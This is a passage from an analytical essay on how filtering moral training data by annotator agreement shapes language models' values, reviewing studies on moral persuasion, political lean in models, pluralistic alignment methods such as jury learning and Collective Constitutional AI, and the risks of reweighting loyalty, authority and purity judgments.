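The prediction clearly fails for immigrants' rights. Arguments about harm and fairness favour these rights about as strongly as they favour divorce, yet support for them has fallen. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing migration made people worry about economic consequences that the moral arguments leave out.

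Liberty may also account for part of the correlation, because the argument advantage in this study included liberty as well as harm and fairness. "Everyone should be free to do as they want" supports the permissive side of almost any question about private conduct. The 2019 test used only harm and fairness, so it is better evidence on this question.

The correlation between change and the advantage in *binding* arguments was −0.65, about as strong as the main result but in the opposite direction. We would expect both correlations if people around the world were losing interest in tradition and purity mainly for reasons other than arguments, perhaps because they were getting richer. Opinion moved faster in societies that gave more priority to care and fairness, as the theory predicts, but that fits the other explanation too.

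The choice of issues also limits the conclusion. About half of the 33 concern sex, marriage, abortion or gender roles, and none is about taxes or welfare. So the results support a link between permissive views and a morality of harm and fairness, but they can't show a link between that morality and left-wing economics. The permissive trend may not be permanent either. Gallup has noted that Americans' long drift towards liberal views on sex and marriage has recently moderated, and doesn't know whether the moderation will last.

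### Can arguments about care and fairness persuade both sides?

Jansson and Strimling's *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (2025) tested whether harm and fairness arguments work on everyone, which opinion trends can't show directly. The experiment had 375 American participants. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, they first reported their values and politics, then took positions on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. They then read short arguments based either on care and fairness or on loyalty, authority and respect for tradition.

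Arguments from care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while the others persuaded only conservatives. People's own moral values mattered more than their political affiliation. The theory requires this pattern, but the evidence here is one fairly small experiment, and Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments on moral persuasion gave mixed results. People who change their answer just after reading an argument may later change it back.

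Research on education offers some indirect support. *The Value Clarification Hypothesis*, a preprint based on American surveys, found that more educated liberals held more liberal views, but that education made almost no difference among strong conservatives. The researchers think education helps people match their opinions to their values. For someone who cares mostly about harm and fairness, that means becoming more liberal, while a conservative's wider set of values favours some liberal views and some conservative ones. If the researchers are right, a model that applied only harm and fairness, and applied them very consistently, might end up more liberal than a typical liberal. That is a guess, since the studies only looked at people.

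### Why an agreement filter is different

Like public debate, an agreement filter favours moral views that different kinds of people can accept. But debate selects among arguments over decades, whereas the filter keeps whatever judgments annotators agree on when they are asked, even if that consensus is about to break up.

Suppose that 5% of people accept some private act, and that the odds of acceptance multiply by 1.9 every ten years, as they have for homosexuality worldwide. The table shows what the four-of-five rule would do to 1,000 scenarios about such acts at different times.

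| When the builder collects the data | Share who accept the act | Kept as "wrong" | Kept as "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 977 | 0 |
| 40 years later | 41% | 325 | 92 |
| 80 years later | 90% | 0 | 918 |

An early dataset would contain the traditional verdict almost without exception, even though the permissive side had the better harm and fairness arguments throughout, and a late one would contain the permissive verdict just as consistently. In between, the filter would remove most of the scenarios. If filtered data is permissive today, it is probably because opinion in the annotators' society has already shifted on many of these questions.

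### Conservatives use harm and fairness too

Conservatives endorse care nearly as much as liberals do, and base many of their positions on it. Opponents of abortion, for example, argue that it kills a child. People who reject that argument can still see its force, which would explain why the argument advantage is much smaller for abortion than for homosexuality.

The size of the advantage may also depend on the country. In the data behind *The Value Clarification Hypothesis*, legal abortion for any reason had an argument advantage of −0.01 in the United States and 0.36 in New Zealand. Americans thought harm and fairness supported the two sides about equally. This is some evidence against the assumption that arguments are much the same everywhere, although the wording of the question differed slightly. An American dataset in which abortion was judged only by harm and fairness could favour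 either side.

Fairness is even less tied to the left, because *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) warns that people who tell a survey fairness matters may mean proportionality instead of equality. The researchers therefore asked 1,005 Americans about specific everyday violations of each principle. A conservative who opposes a welfare programme because other people earned the money is making a fairness argument that doesn't depend on loyalty, authority or purity.

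### Two issues: same-sex marriage and progressive taxation

Arguments from harm and fairness fairly clearly support allowing same-sex marriage. A couple who can't marry lack a right that other couples have, and may suffer for it. Opponents can also argue from harm, for instance that children do worse, but their case rests mostly on religion and tradition. In the same data, the argument advantage of allowing these marriages was 0.47 in the United States and 0.62 in New Zealand. A model that gave no weight to authority or purity would disregard most of the arguments against same-sex marriage but hardly any of the arguments for it.

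Progressive taxation, which means taking a larger *share* of higher incomes, is different because both sides argue from fairness. Scheve and Stasavage (2015), in *Taxing the Rich*, describe three views of what it means for the state to treat taxpayers as equals:

- Equal treatment: everyone should pay the same rate.
- Ability to pay: everyone should give up the same amount of well-being.
- Compensation: the rich should pay more where this makes up for some other unfairness.

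Fairness as equal treatment rules out progressive taxation, while fairness as compensation can justify it. Whether fairness as ability to pay requires higher rates for the rich depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Suppose one person earns $50,000 and pays 20%, or $10,000, and another earns $500,000. If well-being grows with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling adds the same amount, the richer person loses an equal amount of well-being by paying $100,000, which is also 20%. If money loses value faster, and well-being is −1/y for an income of y, the equal sacrifice is about $357,000, or 71%. Two people could therefore agree that a tax should demand an equal sacrifice from everyone and still differ by 51 percentage points on the richer person's rate.

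Many voters hold the equal treatment view. In an article for Good Authority, Scheve and Stasavage report that roughly a third of Americans in their surveys preferred the same tax rate at every income level. *Equal Treatment and the Inelasticity of Tax Policy to Rising Inequality* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2023) reports that people with stronger equal treatment beliefs were less supportive of higher taxes on the rich in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Scheve and Stasavage also ran an experiment that prompted some Americans to think about fairness by having them consider a system that gives educated people more votes. Those people then put more weight on equal treatment and moved to the right, becoming less supportive of progressive taxation.

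Removing authority and purity would hardly change the tax debate, since neither side relies on them much. A model's view on tax would depend on which idea of fairness it had learned, and a dataset of everyday scenarios about queues and shared bills might not determine which one it learns.

Other economic questions lean further left than taxation, though, so taxation is a favourable example for sceptics of the hypothesis. In the American data, the argument advantage was 0.45 for the view that government should help people pay medical bills, and 0.37 for the view that it should do everything possible to raise poor people's living standards. Both views are fairly direct applications of care.

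Some of that lean probably comes from the list of arguments. Vartanova and colleagues used three fairness arguments: that people are treated differently, that someone acts unfairly and that someone is denied their rights. None was about keeping what one has earned. A respondent who thought welfare was unfair to taxpayers could only choose the vague argument that someone acts unfairly. A list that included proportionality would presumably have given the right more support, but nobody seems to have tried one on these questions.

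### Giving language models a moral profile

Yuan, Ma and colleagues looked for this link between morality and politics in 12 language models, including GPT-5.2 and several much smaller ones (*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, January 2026). They told a model that its moral outlook matched a set of questionnaire answers, which either endorsed or rejected one moral foundation. The model then answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10.

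The table shows the average difference between endorsing a foundation and rejecting it. Negative numbers mean further left or more libertarian.

| Foundation endorsed | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 |

This is the most direct evidence that a harm-centred model would lean left. The result is a little surprising, because care and fairness moved the models more on economics than on social questions, while public opinion research mostly linked these values to views on private conduct. The models have evidently learned to associate compassion with left-wing economics.

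But these shifts compare endorsing a value with rejecting it, so they don't show how far a model moves from its normal position. Most models in the study were already on the economic left and socially libertarian without any moral instructions. Endorsing care may have changed their answers very little, while the unusual instruction to reject it may have moved them far to the right. The questionnaire also matters, because one of its six fairness items condemns rich children inheriting a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. A model that has to agree with that will naturally sound left-wing about money, whereas an item about proportionality might have had the opposite effect.

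Yuan and colleagues also tested utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise overall benefit. Few moralities are more centred on welfare, yet endorsing it moved the models to the right by 2.35 points and towards authoritarianism by 1.95. In a comparison of two groups of 30 people, those who leaned utilitarian were also less left-wing and less libertarian than those who didn't. The researchers made no such human comparison for care or fairness. The utilitarian result suggests that a concern with harm doesn't by itself make a model left-wing. It also matters whether the model will accept harm to a few people to benefit many.

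### Does it favour one party?

A model can give permissive or left-wing answers without favouring a party. Its answers on abortion or gay rights would be closer to the Democratic platform than the Republican one, but it might still rate a lying Democrat and a lying Republican equally harshly.

As permissive views spread, they also stop separating Democrats from Republicans. Baldassarri and Park, in *Was There a Culture War?*, found that both parties' supporters became more progressive on moral issues, with Democrats changing first. On economic and civil rights issues, by contrast, views increasingly followed party lines. A dataset of moral judgments that both parties' voters now accept could therefore look liberal by the standards of 1975 and neutral by today's.

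Arguments from fairness can also hurt either party's candidates. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* reports experiments from the 2016 presidential election. Liberals who read a fairness-based message against Hillary Clinton supported her less than those who read a loyalty-based one. Among conservatives, a loyalty-based message against Donald Trump reduced support for him more than a fairness-based one did. This last result counts against the simplest version of moral argument theory, in which all kinds of argument persuade conservatives equally well.

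In one version of their test, Yuan and colleagues told models to act as political strategists and choose the answers most likely to appeal to a voter with a given moral profile. The economic shift for fairness grew from −6.52 to −8.44. Models seem to associate caring about fairness with being firmly on the left, which could matter if a campaign used one to write its messages. But the Political Compass has no questions about particular parties or candidates, so to detect a party bias, researchers would have to give models pairs of scenarios that differ only in the politician's party and compare the verdicts.

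## Should moral training data be selected by agreement, and what are the alternatives?

A developer could accept that filtering training data by agreement narrows a model's morality and still want to do it. People of every religion and political party use the same few AI assistants, and somebody has to decide which moral views those assistants act on. Choosing views that nearly everyone holds seems the least presumptuous option.

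### The case for acting on what people share

The philosopher John Rawls made a similar argument about laws. He observed that free people who reason carefully still end up with different religions and moral outlooks. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on Rawls and the personhood of AI systems, explains that he thought reasonable people should expect to go on disagreeing about their deepest convictions. He therefore looked for principles of justice that each of them could support from within their own outlook. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, while an atheist might support it because he thinks the state should not interfere with belief. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

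Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, applied the idea to AI. He argues that even a developer who had found the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone of it, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who disagree. He says the developer should instead look for principles that people with different beliefs widely consider fair. One of his main candidates is human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, for different reasons in each.

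An agreement filter resembles a crude version of Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks support the same principles for different reasons. The filter keeps an example if enough annotators condemn the act, whatever their reasons. Machidon and colleagues found that annotators agreed more on verdicts than on reasons, as Rawls would expect.

But Rawls wanted agreement only on basic political rules. Citizens who support religious freedom can keep their views about chastity or honouring their parents, and live by them. People ask chatbots about these private matters. Rawls's argument is therefore a good reason to keep a contested religious rule out of the law, but a much weaker reason to keep it out of a chatbot's training data. He also wanted a consensus to be stable, so that people still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. Five annotators each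 labelling an action "wrong" once doesn't show that their agreement is stable in this way.

### Whose agreement?

Gabriel thought it might be premature to talk of an overlapping consensus on AI. He discusses Anna Jobin and colleagues' survey of 84 AI ethics documents, which found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. That list includes harm and fairness but nothing that clearly corresponds to loyalty, authority or purity. However, companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. The same words also meant different things in different documents. For example, "fairness" might cover only procedures in one document, but also who ends up better off in another.

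Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, make a similar complaint about Delphi, a model that gives short moral verdicts. Its developers described their training data as diverse, but where the source datasets gave information about their annotators, they were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States. Talat and colleagues point out that combining several such datasets doesn't make the moral views in them diverse.

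Recruiting a wider pool of raters would answer the objection, but if the developer keeps the agreement rule, the filter will discard more of the items that the new raters judge differently. This happened in the worked example when secular raters joined the devout ones.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that a global consensus has real value only if it results from deep and inclusive discussion, partly because the people affected have a right to be heard. Selecting data by agreement can't meet this condition, however wide the pool of annotators, because they work alone and don't discuss their judgments.

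### The model still has to answer

A developer can remove sex before marriage from the training data, but users will still ask about it, and the model will still answer.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, studied how models handle questions that divide people. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each dilemma had about 32 human judgments, for a total of 51,776. They used software to rewrite the posts, to reduce the risk that models would remember them. Then they gave each dilemma to ten models as many times as people had judged it, and compared how often people and models called the behaviour acceptable.

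The models' judgments were close to people's when at least 90% of the commenters agreed. When commenters were split almost evenly, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on average. Even the best models often repeated a single verdict on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable", so they tended to be permissive about disputed conduct rather than neutral. The models had been through every kind of training, so the study doesn't show which kind was responsible.

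The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Autonomy, care and well-being made up 46% of the values Russo and colleagues found in the models' explanations, compared with 12% in people's explanations. A model-based classifier extracted the values, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is large.

One reply is that a model can refuse to take sides. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) goes further and argues that a real conflict of values should be visible to the people deliberating about it, rather than averaged out. A developer could then treat the agreed judgments as a minimum the model always respects, and teach it to describe the competing views on everything else.

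This seems to be the most defensible form of selection, but a developer who wants a model to say "people disagree about this" has to train it on disputed scenarios. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on clear cases were poor at recognising contentious ones.

### Agreement, truth and importance

Talat and colleagues make the more basic objection that it is a category error to treat morality as something a crowd's average can estimate, because no measurement can show whether the average is right. By contrast, when Francis Galton reported in 1907 that a crowd's average guess of an ox's weight was very close, he could compare it with the true weight. They cite majority views they consider wrong, including present-day prejudice against Roma people in parts of Europe, and past American support for slavery and hostility to homosexuality.

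The filter is stricter than a majority vote and removes many labels that express a contested prejudice, but a larger share of the remaining labels express it. Suppose that 60% of the pool share a prejudice and a builder collects 1,000 scenarios about it. With a majority vote of five raters, 683 labels express the prejudice and 317 reject it. With the four-of-five rule, 337 express it and 87 reject it, so the prejudiced share rises from 68% to 79%.

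A better answer is that the case for selecting by agreement never depended on the agreed judgments being true. Gabriel describes the problem as political rather than metaphysical, with the aim of avoiding imposing one group's morality on another. That is a fair reply to the ox example, but it doesn't help the Roma, because a consensus among other people can impose on them too. Gabriel accepts this. He wants limits on AI even where an oppressive practice has wide support, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

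Talat and colleagues also say that societies change their moral views through debate, so people need a way to contest a verdict. An average of several thousand anonymous responses doesn't give them one. Written principles are easier to contest, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can read and debate a constitution much more easily than the choices of crowdworkers.

Talat and colleagues would prefer machines not to make moral judgments at all. A seat belt protects people without understanding ethics, and they think AI could have similar safety features. That may be workable for a self-driving car, but it is harder for an assistant whose users ask whether they should forgive their sister.

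Agreement is also a poor guide to how important a moral question is. Almost everyone would agree that running a blender at five in the morning is rude, but people have argued about capital punishment for centuries. Selecting by agreement would therefore keep the blender example and drop the question of capital punishment.

### Keeping the votes

The simplest alternative is to keep every scenario with its votes. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends the term "variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels, because "disagreement" suggests that only one label can be right.

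If a share q of raters called an act wrong, and the model gives "wrong" a probability p, training can minimise

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

This is smallest when p = q, so if raters split three to two on a scenario, training moves the model's probability for the majority answer towards 60%. With a majority label, q becomes 1 and training moves that probability towards 100%.

The main cost is paying for enough raters. If 70% of the pool would condemn an act, the share who condemn it in a sample of five will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. With 50 raters, the typical error falls to 6 or 7 points, but the ratings cost ten times as much. The errors partly cancel out over many similar scenarios, so a model can still learn something useful from five votes per scenario. The votes reflect only the views of the people who cast them, so this method doesn't correct for a narrow pool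 of raters.

A study by Russo and colleagues suggests that a developer could bring a model closer to human judgments without collecting much new data. They worked out how often people mention each of 60 values when discussing a given topic, such as family. They then drew random value profiles from those frequencies and told a model to reason from a different profile each time. This improved the match with human judgments by 64.3%. The method needs no retraining, but the profiles came from Reddit users, and a developer would have to collect others for other populations.

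*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested models on choices between two patients who need a transplant. The models tended to make one firm recommendation even where people persistently disagreed. Training on a small number of human decisions brought the models' choices closer to people's and made them express indecision more often, but they still didn't learn when people are undecided.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers match the spread of answers in a population. Taken literally, this means that if 70% of people condemn an act, the model would tell seven users out of ten that it is wrong and the other three that it is fine. The totals would match the population, but none of those users would learn that people disagree. If 5% of people approve of beating children, one user in twenty would hear that it is acceptable. It seems better for the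 model to report the distribution than to sample from it.

### Predicting individuals and choosing a jury

A vote count shows how many annotators disagreed with the majority, but not which ones. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by predicting each annotator's labels separately, which helped most for purity and authority. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) builds a decision procedure on the same idea.

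Their system learns to predict how every annotator in a dataset would label a new text. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, or more religious people when a comment is about religion. The system repeatedly draws annotators who match that makeup, predicts their labels, and combines the results into a verdict. It can also show the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

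Gordon and colleagues tested a system that predicts how individual jurors would rate offensive online comments. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset would have supplied by default. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone.

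For moral questions, the choice of jury could easily decide the outcome. In the worked example, devout and secular raters condemn a purity scenario with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45. A jury of six devout and six secular members would cast, on average, 8.4 of its 12 votes for "wrong", and an all-secular jury would cast 5.4. The developer still chooses whose morality wins, but the choice is explicit, so other people can see it and object.

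A jury of simulated annotators has two main drawbacks. The builder has to record who the annotators are, and ETHICS and several similar datasets have no such record. Simulated people may also disagree less than real ones. Lowmanstone and colleagues used methods from film recommendation to predict how each annotator would have labelled texts they never saw. On the Social Chemistry rules with five ratings each, the data completed with these predictions had less variance, and the share of annotators who disagreed with the majority fell by six percentage points. Training a model on completed data also made its predictions worse. A simulated jury might therefore bring back some of the narrowing it was supposed to prevent.

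### Quotas and thresholds for each domain

If the filter removes too many purity scenarios, a builder could set a quota for them. In the worked example, the builder would have to start with about 1,750 purity scenarios instead of 1,000 to end up with as many purity scenarios as harm scenarios, and pay for about 3,700 extra judgments.

The quota restores the number of scenarios but not their variety. A scenario about eating pizza off a corpse passes the agreement filter much more easily than one about sex before marriage, so the builder would mostly fill the quota with scenarios like the first.

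A lower agreement threshold for purity would include the disputed scenarios. If a bare majority were enough, all 1,000 would stay, but similar acts would often get opposite labels by chance, and the model would learn each label as if it were settled. A lower threshold makes sense only if the builder also keeps the votes, in which case there's little reason to have a threshold.

Both methods also require someone to sort the scenarios by domain first, and the annotators of the Twitter corpus often disagreed about which domains applied. Nobody seems to have tested quotas or thresholds of this kind on moral data, so their effect on a trained model is unknown.

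### Asking the same person twice

Dataset builders filter by agreement partly to remove mistakes, but asking annotators the same question again is a more direct way to find them. An annotator who clicked the wrong button will probably give a different answer the second time, while one who holds an unusual moral view will probably repeat it.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated some of the choices in every session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks, and changed the order of the patients and their details. The second of their two studies had 82 participants, and each repeated choice appeared twice per session.

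| Choice | Share who favoured the more popular patient | How often people gave their own usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy choices | 99% to nearly 100% | 99% to nearly 100% |
| First disputed choice | 63% | 86% |
| Second disputed choice | 53% | 86% |
| Third disputed choice | 72% | 88% |

Answers to the second disputed choice split almost evenly. If everyone had been guessing, each person's more frequent answer would have made up about 60% of their answers. The actual figure was 86%, so most of the disagreement was between people who consistently held different views, but an agreement filter would treat it as noise.

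People did change their answers more on the disputed choices, especially on those they found difficult. Other kinds of moral judgment aren't perfectly stable either. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) summarises a study in which people judged whether someone should sacrifice one person to save others, then did so again about a week later. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, and people abandoned 14% of their original judgments. Rehren found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that answers to the moral foundations questionnaire were about as stable as judgments on these dilemmas.

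The method needn't take much extra work. In the worked example, 464 scenarios fail the four-of-five rule. Asking the same five people again about only those would add 2,320 judgments to the original 10,000. The builder could then keep a scenario as disputed if the raters repeat their answers, and repair or drop it if they don't.

People can change their answers for reasons other than correcting a mistake, though. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their new scores had correlations of only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier ones, but 0.68 with each other. They may have come to understand the task in the same way. With moral questions, someone may also change their answer because they are torn, and it would be a pity to delete those cases as errors. An answer that stays the same can also be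 a mistake, because a person can misread a scenario the same way both times.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) addresses that last problem by having annotators explain their labels and check the explanations. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the annotators checked their own work, and to 0.69 after they checked each other's. Self-checking should work for moral judgments too. Peer checking is riskier because secular colleagues might reject a devout annotator's reason as an error, which would again filter labels by agreement.

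### Agreement across groups

Some developers look for views that opposing groups share, so that a large group can't simply outvote a small one. In October 2023 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model this way with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

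They recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative in age, gender, income and region, but only among people who had some familiarity with generative AI. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals through Polis, a website for large-scale deliberation. Software divided the voters into two groups by their voting patterns. Each statement s then got a score,

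GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B),

which Huang and colleagues call group-aware consensus. The best statements became principles, and a model learned to follow them by the same method that Anthropic used for its own constitution.

A statement can fail this process even when a large majority agrees with it, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* isn't quite right to object that the process involves a kind of majority rule. Suppose group A has 65% of the voters and all of them agree with a statement, while group B is evenly split. About 82% of all voters agree, but the statement scores only 0.50, and the lowest score that got in was about 0.723. Even a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have narrowly failed, with a score of 0.72.

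Huang and colleagues chose that cut-off for comparability, not for a moral reason. They went down the ranking until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. Because the score is a product, it also falls as groups are added, even if agreement within each group stays the same. At 90% agreement in each group, a statement scores 0.81 and passes with two groups, but scores 0.66 and fails with four.

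Some binding concerns survived in general form. The public's principles include being as law-abiding as possible, using good manners in every situation, and helping communities to flourish together. Statements that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, both failed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. Removing both sides of a dispute does not make the model neutral, because it will still lean one way when a user's request raises the dispute.

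They also trained a second model on Anthropic's own principles and kept everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test of social stereotypes, and was equally good at language and mathematics. The two models didn't measurably differ in which political groups' opinions their answers most resembled. The public model's answers were slightly less like every group's, probably because it declined to answer more often. So replacing much of a constitution didn't noticeably move the model to the left or the right. But the researchers didn't directly measure how well the models followed their principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles.

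Cross-group methods protect minorities from being outvoted, but they can deepen the selection that a filter starts. Suppose that a builder shows each purity scenario to five devout raters and five secular ones, and keeps it only if the majority in both groups gives the same verdict. The devout majority condemns the act almost every time (99.9%), and the secular majority 40.7% of the time. The two verdicts match with probability

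0.999 × 0.407 + 0.001 × 0.593 ≈ 0.41,

so the rule drops about 59% of the scenarios. The four-of-five filter on an evenly mixed pool drops 44%.

That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the cross-group rule uses ten raters and the filter only five, so the table adds two other rules that use ten raters. As before, the assumed probability of condemning each harm scenario is 0.95 in both groups.

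| Rule | Harm scenarios kept | Purity scenarios kept | Purity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of five raters agree, mixed pool | 977 | 559 | 36% |
| Same majority in two panels of five, both from the mixed pool | 998 | 727 | 42% |
| Same majority in the devout panel and the secular panel | 998 | 407 | 29% |
| Eight of ten raters agree, five from each group | 988 | 342 | 26% |

The second and third rows differ only in how the builder assigns people to panels. Separating the devout from the secular raises the loss from 27% to 59%, so requiring agreement between the groups causes most of the loss. The last row shows that an ordinary filter with ten raters can lose even more. Adding raters doesn't help the cross-group rule. With 101 raters in each group, the secular group's majority verdict would nearly always be "not wrong", and the rule would drop about 84% of the purity scenarios.

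Collective Constitutional AI scores statements instead of acts, but its formula would have a similar effect. A statement with 95% support in both groups scores 0.90, but one with 95% in one group and 45% in the other scores 0.43, far below the cut-off. Although the method is designed to be fair to both groups, it would still leave the model with few statements from a moral domain that matters much more to one group than to the other.

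*Positive Alignment* values these public processes as a source of legitimacy, but also asks how communities with different ideas of a good life could create models that serve them. Separate models would remove the need to find values that all the communities share, but would also give each community's majority more power over its dissenters.

### What restoring the binding domains would risk

Suppose a builder decides that purity is underrepresented and counts each surviving purity scenario 1.75 times to balance the domains. In the worked example, the model then learns from the equivalent of 924 condemnations and 54 acquittals, although 30% of the pool had no objection to these acts. The resulting model is stricter about purity than the people who judged the scenarios.

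Training a model to give more weight to authority, loyalty and purity hardly matters if the scenarios concern pizza and corpses. But if they concern homosexuality, or what a widow may eat, the model would be teaching norms that many of the people who live under them find oppressive. If a young woman asks whether she can refuse a marriage her parents have arranged, the model could tell her to obey. It could tell someone whose brother is violent that families should keep such things to themselves.

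Wide support within a community doesn't remove the problem. Gabriel notes that many people have preferences about how others behave, including in their sex lives, and that acting on these preferences can restrict others' freedom. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities often learn to want less. People who live under a norm may therefore agree with it partly because they have given up hoping for something better.

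Leaving out the binding domains also causes problems. A devout user may get advice that treats their religion as a personal quirk, and a visitor to a Japanese shrine may not learn that throwing a stone into the offering box is deeply offensive. But much of this comes from missing knowledge, which a developer can supply without teaching the model to condemn anyone. Labels can record who objects to an act and why, instead of just marking it "wrong". The model could then help an observant Muslim keep a fast and help someone else leave Islam.

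This would work less well when one user's norm governs another person's life, as when a father asks how to make his daughter dress modestly. The model's answer will give his concern some weight or none, and the way the votes are stored can't settle how much it should get. Wrongly siding with the father is the more serious mistake, because he can ask an imam if the answer is unsympathetic, while a daughter who reads in an apparently neutral model's answer that she must obey may have nobody else to ask. That is a reason to restore loyalty, authority and purity to the training data first as information about what people believe, and to train the model to condemn acts on those grounds only when the people subject to the norm would condemn them too.
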